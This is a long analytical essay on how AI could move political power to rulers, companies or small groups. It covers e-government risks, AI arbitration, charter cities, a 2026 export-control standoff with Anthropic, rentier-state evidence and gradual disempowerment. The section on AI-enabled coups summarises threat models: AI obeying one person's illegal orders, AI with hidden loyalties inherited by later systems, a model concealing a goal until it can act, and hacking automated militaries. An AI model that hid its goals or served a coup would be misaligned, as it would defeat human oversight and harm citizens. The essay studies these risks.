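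Suppose a future Estonian government wanted to identify everyone who gave money to the opposition and look for something to use against them. X-Road's design would slow it down, because each register's owner controls access and each request leaves a signed record. If the plan needed ten registers and each owner independently had a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply is only

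$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

But ministers could replace register owners who refused consent, or combine the registers so that they needed only one person's consent. The anti-money-laundering unit has already proposed combining data from several registers to look for suspicious patterns, and Madise warned that nobody had properly assessed the risks. A hostile government could also pass a law that hid its searches from the tracker, so that only the government could read the log.

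The American experience in 2025 suggests this might not take long. *Estonian E-Government*, an essay by a former adviser to the Estonian government and members of Congress, draws two lessons from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Many supposed legal limits on the executive turned out to be customs, and whoever controls key software has enormous leverage over an administration. Estonia also relies on customs, though they are stronger in some respects.

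Some protections would survive a change of government better than others. A new government can't misuse data that the state never collected, and judges or an opposition-led committee could hold copies of the access log that ministers can't alter. Estonia keeps backups of important registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. These would help the country recover from an invasion but wouldn't restrain a government that came to power at home, which would control the embassy. AI that refuses illegal orders might help, but only if ministers couldn't replace it.

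The greatest danger may be that a government can shut people out of digital services. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 ID cards overnight because of a security flaw, and owners had to update them before using their cards online again. This was a sensible response to a real threat, but a ruler could use the same power against a few hundred critics, who would then find it much harder to sign contracts, run a company or use their bank accounts. Estonians can still vote on paper, and keeping a similar alternative for payments and benefits would limit what a government could take away by suspending someone's digital ID.

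## Private control of public functions

One version of premise 4 is that AI will move power from states to private owners. More of life would then come under private governance, in which firms or associations, rather than the state, supply rules, dispute settlement or security. An Estonian whose digital ID the government suspended could sue, complain to the Chancellor of Justice and vote for another party, but a customer whose account a company closes may only be able to complain to the company.

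Private control of public functions threatens democracy more when people cannot leave. When a city contracts out rubbish collection, the council still sets the terms, and voters can blame it if the bins overflow. Two builders can choose to take a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A company that governs people with nowhere else to go is more like a state without elections. In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, and a court convicted Grace Marsh of trespass for handing out religious leaflets on its pavement. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1946 because the town functioned like any other. American courts have declined to apply that ruling to online platforms.

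### How Uber got ahead of the law

Uber's early years show how a private system can replace public regulation before any legislature votes for it. In October 2010, a few months after UberCab launched in San Francisco, regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Lyft, and later Uber, let people without a commercial licence drive passengers in their own cars. In September 2013, California became the first state to create a legal category for these services, which by then had many loyal users who would have resented a ban. The new rules required insurance and background checks but left fares and the number of cars to the companies.

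In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond calls this a "microcosmic regime change" and says that taxis often survive only through legal privileges such as special access to airports. People who had relied on the old rules bore part of the cost. Many New York drivers had borrowed to buy taxi permits, whose price fell from about $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 four years later.

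Regulators could resist Uber. When Denmark required taxis to have meters and seat sensors in 2017, Uber left the country. An AI service that gives medical or legal advice could use Uber's strategy, and might have millions of users before legislators decided whether it needed a licence.

### AI arbitrators

In arbitration, both sides of a dispute agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling instead of a court's. AI makes the reading and writing involved cheaper. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, the largest American provider, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Hinckley Allen puts the limit at $25,000. The AI summarises the case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review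 and sign.

The association estimates that this cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by at least 20 to 25 percent. Those figures were still forecasts in March 2026, when the tool had not produced any awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes the lack of awards partly to the fact that both sides must agree to use the tool.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), the founders of a rival service called Arbitrus.ai, are much more ambitious. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, they predict an "Arbitration State" in which private AI judges gradually outcompete public courts. They say their system cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but one of their footnotes estimates that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a small case, which they consider unusually cheap. They tested the system themselves on 100 hypothetical cases and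 reported no hallucinations and two unsupported sources.

Even an Arbitration State would need an ordinary state to enforce its awards. If the loser won't pay, the winner has to ask a court to seize the money, which American courts do under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The act lets judges overturn an award only for a few reasons, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that an invented citation in an award would be enough to overturn it.

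States can also restrict AI arbitration. A California law signed by the governor on 30 September 2026 forbids arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, and the Daily Journal predicted that it would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. But Horton thinks federal law may override a complete ban.

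AI arbitration is a concern for democracy when one side writes the contract, but not when it settles a dispute between two builders. Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that more than 60 million American workers had to take disputes with their employer to arbitration. Parties can agree to the AI arbitrator in advance. If the association extends it to employment, as it expects to, a company could put that agreement in every job contract, and a worker could avoid the AI only by turning down the job.

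### Guards, cameras and account bans

Private security is already common. South Africa has at least three working private guards for every police officer. Much of a guard's job is watching, which AI can do cheaply. Hammond imagines neighbourhoods that buy their own drones and link hundreds of cameras, so that residents get an alert when the system recognises a known burglar's walk. The neighbourhood would still need police to search a suspect's home and a court to imprison anyone.

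Private security can help or harm people who don't buy it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so it reduced car theft generally, and LoJack owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit. By contrast, burglars would know which neighbourhoods had Hammond's cameras, and some would presumably go to places that couldn't afford them.

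Hammond sees an advantage in companies facing looser legal limits than governments, and calls airports "mini, opt-in surveillance states". Casinos and comedy clubs are better examples, since federal officers do most of the searching in American airports. A comedy club can take your phone at the door, and most people accept this because they can go elsewhere.

Online platforms rely on the state less than arbitrators or guards do, because they can enforce a ban themselves. AI lets them check every post and settle every dispute between buyers and sellers at little cost. The law still defines their duties. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most lawsuits over what users post. The European Union requires them to explain why they removed something and to let users appeal. Those rights matter most to people who can't easily leave, such as a seller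 who earns nearly everything through one marketplace.

### Próspera

Charter cities take private governance further by putting a company in charge of a whole territory. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has its own rules for taxes, trade and justice, according to an editorial critical of the project (Pineda, 2026, *Próspera*). AI could make such places cheaper to run. A town of a few hundred people can't staff a tax office, a land registry and a commercial court, but it could rent software to do much of their work.

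Próspera also needs Honduras's permission to exist. The country's Supreme Court struck down the first law allowing such zones. A second version survived in 2013, after the constitution was amended and four new justices joined the court, according to The Intercept (2024). Xiomara Castro won the presidency promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law in 2022. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* reports. Próspera warns of possible violence and expropriation.

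The company has responded with a claim for $10.8 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP. The case is before a tribunal under ICSID, the World Bank's system for disputes between investors and states. Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in 2024, and her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed its convention again in March 2026 (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026). Pineda reports that Asfura also signed an agreement with Próspera in July. But the zones were still legally void in September (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026).

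Próspera therefore has power over Honduras, but it gets that power from treaties between states. If it wins its claim, it will have to ask courts in other countries to seize Honduran assets. The claim still raises a problem for democracy, because Hondurans may have to pay billions for a decision they voted for.

### Who leaves public services, and who pays

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and campaign, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers, who were also the most likely to complain, had switched to lorries, and the railway could manage without their money because the government covered its losses. Hirschman thought public schools could decline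 in the same way if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

Exit also affects budgets. Suppose a district spends $100 million on 10,000 pupils, or $10,000 each. If 2,000 of them move to private schools and taxes stay the same, the other 8,000 get $12,500 each. But if voters cut the budget to $70 million, they get only $8,750. Families who have left pay both taxes and school fees, so they have a reason to vote for the cut or ask for their money back. Residents of private communities in New Jersey have already won a similar concession, which requires towns to provide them with services such as snow removal and street lighting or reimburse them for the cost.

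The evidence from schools is mixed. In 1981, Chile began paying for children to attend private schools. Hsieh and Urquiola (2006), in *The effects of generalized school choice on achievement and stratification*, found no sign that this improved average results, and many of the better pupils left the public schools. In *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students*, Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023) found that as a Florida scholarship programme grew, pupils who stayed in public schools in areas with more private competition did better in tests and missed fewer days. The programme was for poorer families, so it didn't mainly remove the most privileged pupils.

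It is harder to test whether people stop supporting services they don't use. Older people are a useful comparison because few have children at school. *Demographic structure and the political economy of public education* (Poterba, 1997) found that American states spent less per child as the share of older residents rose. *Education spending in an aging America* (Harris, Evans and Schwab, 2001) found a much smaller effect within local school districts. One likely reason is that good local schools raise house prices, which gives homeowners a stake in them. People may therefore keep supporting a service they have left if they still benefit from it.

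Poor public health care seems to encourage people to turn to private care. *The demand for private health insurance* (Besley, Hall and Preston, 1999) found that people in parts of Britain with longer waiting lists were more likely to buy private insurance.

Hammond expects AI tutors to cause a "mass exodus" from American public schools. If a good tutor costs $20 a month, poor families could leave too, which would make the result fairer than in Chile. But the children who remained would include many who need help from a person, such as those with severe disabilities. Teaching them would cost more per child, and fewer parents would be left to campaign for them. Hammond also expects tax revenue to fall as income moves from wages to capital, so school budgets might shrink even if public support for them didn't.

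### Would private governments compete?

Libertarians see easy exit as a protection, because a dissatisfied customer can leave today, while a voter is one among millions and may wait years for an election. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), the economist David Friedman proposed replacing even the police with competing protection firms. He argued that because fighting is expensive, the firms would agree in advance on private courts to settle disputes between their customers. Edward Stringham's *Private Governance* (2015) points to London stockbrokers in the eighteenth century, who feared exclusion and so mostly kept deals that the courts refused to enforce.

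This argument is worth taking seriously, especially since governments can treat people badly too. Public agencies ran Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit recoveries, and the victims could not switch to another agency. Private governance works well where people can leave easily and have a better alternative.

Keeping several providers in business is difficult. Suppose two arbitration firms serve 600 and 400 of a town's 1,000 residents, and any two residents are equally likely to have a dispute. A customer of the larger firm will have about 60 percent of their disputes with people who use the same firm and have accepted its rules. For a customer of the smaller firm, the figure is about 40 percent. People therefore have a reason to switch to the larger firm, and each switch increases its advantage.

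The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that one protection firm would come to dominate each area, because everyone wants the firm that wins fights. He thought this would produce a minimal state that arose without violating anyone's rights. Tyler Cowen added in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that if the firms cooperated well enough to keep the peace, they could also collude against customers and shut out new rivals.

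AI adds to the advantages of size. If a system costs $F$ to build and $c$ to run for each case, the average cost over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

If an AI arbitrator costs $10 million to build and $50 per case to run, the average cost per case is $10,050 for a firm with 1,000 cases and $150 for one with 100,000. Data can also favour incumbents. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on its own construction awards, and a new firm would have no such archive.

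New firms could avoid most of the cost of building their own system by renting a general AI model, but then they would depend on its supplier. A regulator could protect competition by making providers recognise each other's rulings, much as telephone companies have to connect each other's calls. Either way, a government would still have to keep the market in governance competitive.

### Could an AI company outgrow a state?

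Companies have defeated states before. The East India Company, an English trading firm, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and governed tens of millions of people who had no say in how the company was run. But it never became more powerful than the British state, and Parliament gradually brought it under control and ended its rule in India in 1858.

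The argument that AI companies could gain control of public functions rests on how few organisations can build the best models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders. Building these models takes enormous data centres and researchers whom most governments can't afford to hire, so a ministry that wants the best AI has to rent it. Hammond forecasts that in the 2040s the owners of computing infrastructure, rather than governments, will decide who may run powerful AI, and large corporations will be as powerful as today's nation-states.

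Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This figure isn't directly comparable to a country's GDP, because a valuation reflects decades of expected profits and GDP covers one year. At a 5 percent return, $965 billion is equivalent to about $48 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the annual spending of the Danish government, which also has courts, police and an army.

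On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying.

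The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the directive, but replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Mythos 5 became available again to its approved users. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if it thinks the company has broken these promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed.

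One letter from the government was therefore enough to make Anthropic, a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, withdraw its best products within hours. The government had this power because Anthropic's offices and staff were within reach of American law. It didn't need to understand the models or build better ones. States also control the electricity and building permits that data centres need.

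The government could lose some of its advantage if it came to depend on the models. In June 2026 most customers could switch to an older model or a competitor's. If tax offices and courts ran on a single company's AI, the company would know that switching it off would also stop much of the government's own work.

An AI company may be much weaker than its home government and still be stronger than most other governments that use its products. Users in Europe lost access to both models although no European government had asked for this, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

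### A victory for which part of the state?

The June shutdown counts against the fear that companies will escape government control, but it gave new power to the president rather than to Congress or the courts. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, Conner had argued that the government now had a de facto licensing system. He accepted that acting against Mythos might have been legitimate, but he objected to one person having this power in secret and without a law passed by Congress.

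Just Security is more reassuring about the law and argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a company with enough to lose may prefer to accept an unlawful demand. Anthropic, for example, was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have threatened the sale.

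Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also make it harder for presidents and companies to trade favours. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while the Democrats wait. The developer might agree to this to get its next model approved sooner.

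## Why rulers depend on people, and how AI could change that

A government that controlled the best AI might also need its own people less. Rulers rely on workers to produce what they tax, on soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and on officials to run the administration. People who can withhold this help can ask for something in return, including the vote. If AI did most of this work, citizens would have less to withhold, and power would shift to rulers, as in one version of premise 4.

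All three kinds of dependence were visible in Berlin in March 1920, when rebel troops seized the city and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The regular army would not fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. A general strike then stopped trains, gas and electricity. Most senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days. He had enough soldiers to take the capital but not the workers and officials he needed to govern. People don't always resist, and human officials carried out Robodebt and the Dutch benefit recoveries, but no ruler can be sure in advance that people will obey.

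### Why elites extended the vote

Rich elites controlled most European governments in the early nineteenth century and could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites extended the vote anyway because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but poorer people had reason to believe that offer only while the threat of revolution lasted.

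Suppose the vote would bring poor people transfers worth $T$ a year, and the elite promises the same sum without the vote. If $q$ is the chance that unrest threatens the elite in a given year, and the elite pays only in those years, the promise is worth on average

$$qT$$

With $T = 10$ and a threat of unrest in one year out of five, the promise is worth 2 a year and the vote is worth 10. People who see this may revolt unless they get the vote. If the threat is present in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth 9 a year, and the elite can probably keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before it became a democracy.

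British politicians were open about their motives. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Fear of revolution could also spread between countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

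A rival explanation for why elites extended the vote is that they came to believe in equality. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this for women's suffrage, which had little effect on how much tax the rich paid. They doubt that it explains why poor men got the vote, because the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe many decades before the Swedish and German elites gave in.

If they are right, AI would end the pressure to share power if it made uprisings hopeless, but not necessarily if it only made them rarer, because elites' promises are least credible when threats are rare. The model also assumes that elites can't take the vote back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) drop that assumption and conclude that redistribution gives the rich a reason to mount a coup. Existing democracies therefore still depend on something that deters coups.

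### Soldiers and the vote

War gave rulers another reason to make concessions. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort. In their account, a ruler has to offer conscripts something only if the enemy is dangerous.

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this link on countries where some men still lacked the vote, using data from the Napoleonic Wars onwards. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year was about 1.5 percent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Conscription did not make women's suffrage more likely, which suggests that men got the vote in return for military service.

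The same study found no sign that conscription led to other democratic reforms or protected democracies from coups. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. French conscripts refused to join an officers' revolt against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but Ingesson and colleagues regard that as an exception.

Rulers' need for huge armies was also temporary. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, examined thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways allowed states to move and feed mass armies in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and Britain had stopped a decade earlier, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. This is good evidence that democracy can outlive one of the conditions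 that helped to create it. However, professional soldiers can still refuse an order, and autonomous weapons would remove that check too.

Better weapons have already helped autocrats. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression and found that they reached most countries faster than economic development did. Broadstreet's *The Perils of Modern Arms* reports that, at the same income per person, autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies.

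### When a ruler can afford to refuse

Equally greedy rulers can respond differently to equally brave protesters, depending on where government revenue comes from. Suppose a protest movement demands free elections and will call a general strike if the ruler refuses. Conceding would make the ruler lose 25 units of wealth and power. In a country where revenue rests on labour, the ruler would lose 60 units from the strike, and so concedes. In a country where revenue comes from machines that keep running during a strike, the ruler would lose only 10, and so refuses.

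People could lose this leverage well before machines did everything. If machines produce a share $m$ of revenue, and a refusal leads to a strike with probability $p$, the ruler concedes only if

$$p(60 - 50m) > 25$$

The ruler stops conceding once machines produce 70 percent of revenue if a strike is certain, or about 37 percent if the chance of a strike is 60 percent.

Soldiers and officials can make up for some of the workers' lost power. If the police refused to break up the protests, and this added 30 to the ruler's losses, even a ruler whose revenue comes entirely from machines would stand to lose 40 in total and would concede. AI that replaced factory and office workers but not the police might therefore leave people with enough leverage to win concessions. The danger is greatest if AI replaces workers, soldiers, police and officials at about the same time.

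### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI produces most wealth, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. They compare such governments with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. A government that taxes work has a financial incentive to build schools, roads and fair courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. Oil revenue weakens that incentive because it requires little more than wells, ports and guards.

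Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and it can't replace the soldiers and officials who serve them. They also argue that some jobs may not be safe even if customers prefer humans. Parents may well want a human teacher, but the government may no longer have a reason to pay for the school.

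In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond the state to the economy and culture. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't function without them. They think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. People can lose this influence without anyone planning it. Companies and ministries adopt AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals have it, and each becomes a little less dependent on people.

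Under gradual disempowerment, elections could continue and people could become richer. Politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and advise them which to pass, and citizens would struggle to understand those laws well enough to object. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, or even extinction.

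*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome as an unlikely worst case. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profits to pay for food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. With advanced AI, the factory could make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house, leaving no sale or wage to tax. Drago and Laine fear that a rich state would have no reason to help people, but in Carvalho's example the state would lack the tax revenue to help them.

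These scenarios leave out much of the resistance one would expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a convincing criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Success depends heavily on timing. In the example above, a strike that works while machines produce 60 percent of revenue fails once they produce 80 percent.

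### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster danger, in which a small group seizes state power by using AI to do work that once required many people's cooperation. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and it identifies three risk factors.

**Loyal AI workforces.** Rulers have to earn the loyalty of human soldiers and officials and can lose it, but developers could build AI that obeys one person. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled what the robots should do when the two conflict, so they carry out some illegal orders. A workforce like this could have kept trains running and ministries open for Wolfgang Kapp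 during the 1920 general strike against his coup in Germany.

**Hidden loyalties.** AI that appears to serve an institution could secretly serve someone else. A company leader could arrange this more easily after replacing most of the employees who might notice and object. If developers used the compromised AI to build later systems, those systems could inherit its loyalty. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can conceal a goal until it has a chance to act on it.

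**Exclusive access.** A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves, leaving courts, legislators and rivals with much weaker systems. Conner gives a mild example, in which an administration secretly gives one party a new model before an election. Companies can have good reasons to restrict access, as when Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved users, but restrictions also give an advantage to the people who have access.

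Automation could also give outsiders a chance to seize power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), plotters might take over an automated military through political subversion or hacking, without having to persuade soldiers to take part, as they once would have.

Forethought's threat model, published in April 2025, depends on AI far more capable than anything available at the time. AI has improved quickly since then, but fully replacing soldiers and labourers would also require capable robots, and published government trials have mostly tested office assistants. Exclusive access to highly capable AI could become a problem first, because it requires neither robot soldiers nor widespread use of AI in government. A plotter also wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Safeguards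 could make it much harder to seize power with AI, especially if governments adopt them before the technology is ready.

### Oil and democracy

Oil is the closest historical test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. But countries with a lot of oil might have been autocracies anyway, since hereditary rulers governed much of the Gulf before anyone found oil there.

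*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) deals with this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise less fully, as it comes to depend on oil. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern for oil or minerals.

*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reexamined the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy. Foreign companies used to take much of the profit, but in the 1970s many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect it themselves. Lall, another political scientist, filled gaps in the data with several sets of plausible estimates instead of dropping incomplete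 records, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers. A collapsing regime can also cause production to fall, as it did in the last years of the Soviet Union, but this is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because before the peak these countries' democracy scores had followed the same trend as other countries'.

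On balance, the evidence therefore favours Ross for recent decades, though an average gain of 9 points is far too small to turn an autocracy into a democracy. The finding about nationalisation, that oil strengthened autocrats when the money reached the government, is especially relevant to AI. If AI profits go mainly to American companies, most other governments will be in the position of oil producers before the 1970s, with a valuable industry whose profits go abroad. Unlike those producers, these governments could also lose the taxes they now collect on wages. They would be more likely to become weak than despotic.

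*Position* (2026) proposes a popular remedy, a tax on AI use, and argues that governments should introduce it before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. The tax could pay for benefits, but it would also make the government rely on AI revenue, which is what worries Drago and Laine. The outcome would depend largely on who controlled the money and whether voters could remove them.

Oil money doesn't always lead rulers to neglect people, either. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor autocracies in the 1970s and later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. By 2010, child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* describes most citizens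 of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, which is a poor description of Oman.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference is that Oman's rulers faced a serious threat of revolt and won support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI, because rulers could detect and defeat most threats without having to win anyone's support. They find Norway more encouraging. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it invested the profits for the public. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, Norway has always needed human workers, police and officials.

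### The United Arab Emirates

In his interview with Forethought, Hammond treats the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. Its citizens enjoy generous benefits, safe streets and efficient services. Hereditary rulers hold power, and political parties are illegal. Hammond considers the country very westernised and a force for a more secular and liberal form of Islam.

The interviewer suggested that conditions are probably quite different for guest workers. Hammond replied that their conditions are better than in some neighbouring states, and called Qatar "pretty bad". Describing only citizens' conditions leaves out most of the country, since about nine in ten residents are foreigners. Foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote or form unions, and those who lose their jobs usually have to find another job or leave the country.

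Guest workers in the Emirates show that rulers don't always share power with the people they depend on. The country relies heavily on foreign labour, but it can replace almost any individual worker and deport people who organise a strike. Labour brings political power only when workers are hard to replace and able to act together. AI could put workers elsewhere in a similar position, even while companies still employed many of them.

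Emirati citizens, by contrast, live well even though the economy could manage without most of their labour. This may be partly because there are only about a million of them to share the country's wealth, and because the ruling families want their loyalty. The precedent is reassuring for people who expect to be in the favoured group, but it doesn't explain why a ruler would include everyone.

A listener commenting on the interview objected that the Emirates is probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The listener mentioned an estimate, based on satellite images, that the group killed about 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher, though the death toll is uncertain. The Emirati government denies arming the group, but United Nations experts described such accusations as credible in 2024. If the accusation is true, a government can be generous to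 its own citizens while helping to kill people whose cooperation it doesn't need. Emiratis who object cannot vote their rulers out.

### Labour's share of American income

If AI were making workers less important to the economy, one might expect their share of income to fall. Employee pay and benefits now make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, down from just under 60 percent around 1970.

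We can infer little about AI's role from this decline. It started too early for AI to explain all of it, and Carvalho cites a 2022 study that found labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. The share can also fall without any worker losing a job. If a chip company's profits double while its wage bill rises by a tenth, labour's share of its income falls even if it has hired more people.

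The labour share of roughly 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the past century comes from a different dataset, which also counts some of what self-employed people earn as pay for labour. The ten-point difference is therefore not a sudden drop.

Labour's share of income is a poor measure of workers' bargaining power. Workers who receive half of all income could stop nearly all production by striking, if the machines can't run without them. To predict whether a ruler could ignore a strike, we would need to know how much output would continue during it.

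Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure the United States is still far from a rentier state, since taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Norway also shows that a country can get a large share of its revenue from a resource and stay democratic.

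### Savings, votes and norms

People who can't earn a living from work could live on what they own. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, so a 3 percent return would give each citizen about $9,000 a year. AI might make a similar fund elsewhere much more valuable. But the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares held by households, so most people would need a large transfer of wealth first.

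Owning capital also protects people less than being needed does. A ruler who seizes a factory can keep using it, but can't seize a worker's skill in the same way. Wealthy owners can threaten to move their money abroad, as Carvalho says top earners did when France raised its highest tax rates in 2013. Citizens with a share in a national fund can't do this because the government holds the money, so their income would depend on working courts and elections.

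Democracies already support many people who don't work. About 40 percent of American adults have no job, and pensioners are among the most politically influential groups in the country because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from AI to people who lose their jobs.

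This is a strong reply to the claim that governments will neglect anyone who pays no tax, because a politician who needs 51 percent of the vote has to please voters whether or not they have jobs. It is a weaker reply to the threat of a coup, because it assumes that a leader who loses an election will leave. Leaders have usually had to leave, partly because soldiers and officials would not serve them if they stayed. Pensioners also live among workers, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. There has never been a democracy where hardly any voters did work the state needed, so it is unknown whether voters would keep control of the state in those conditions.

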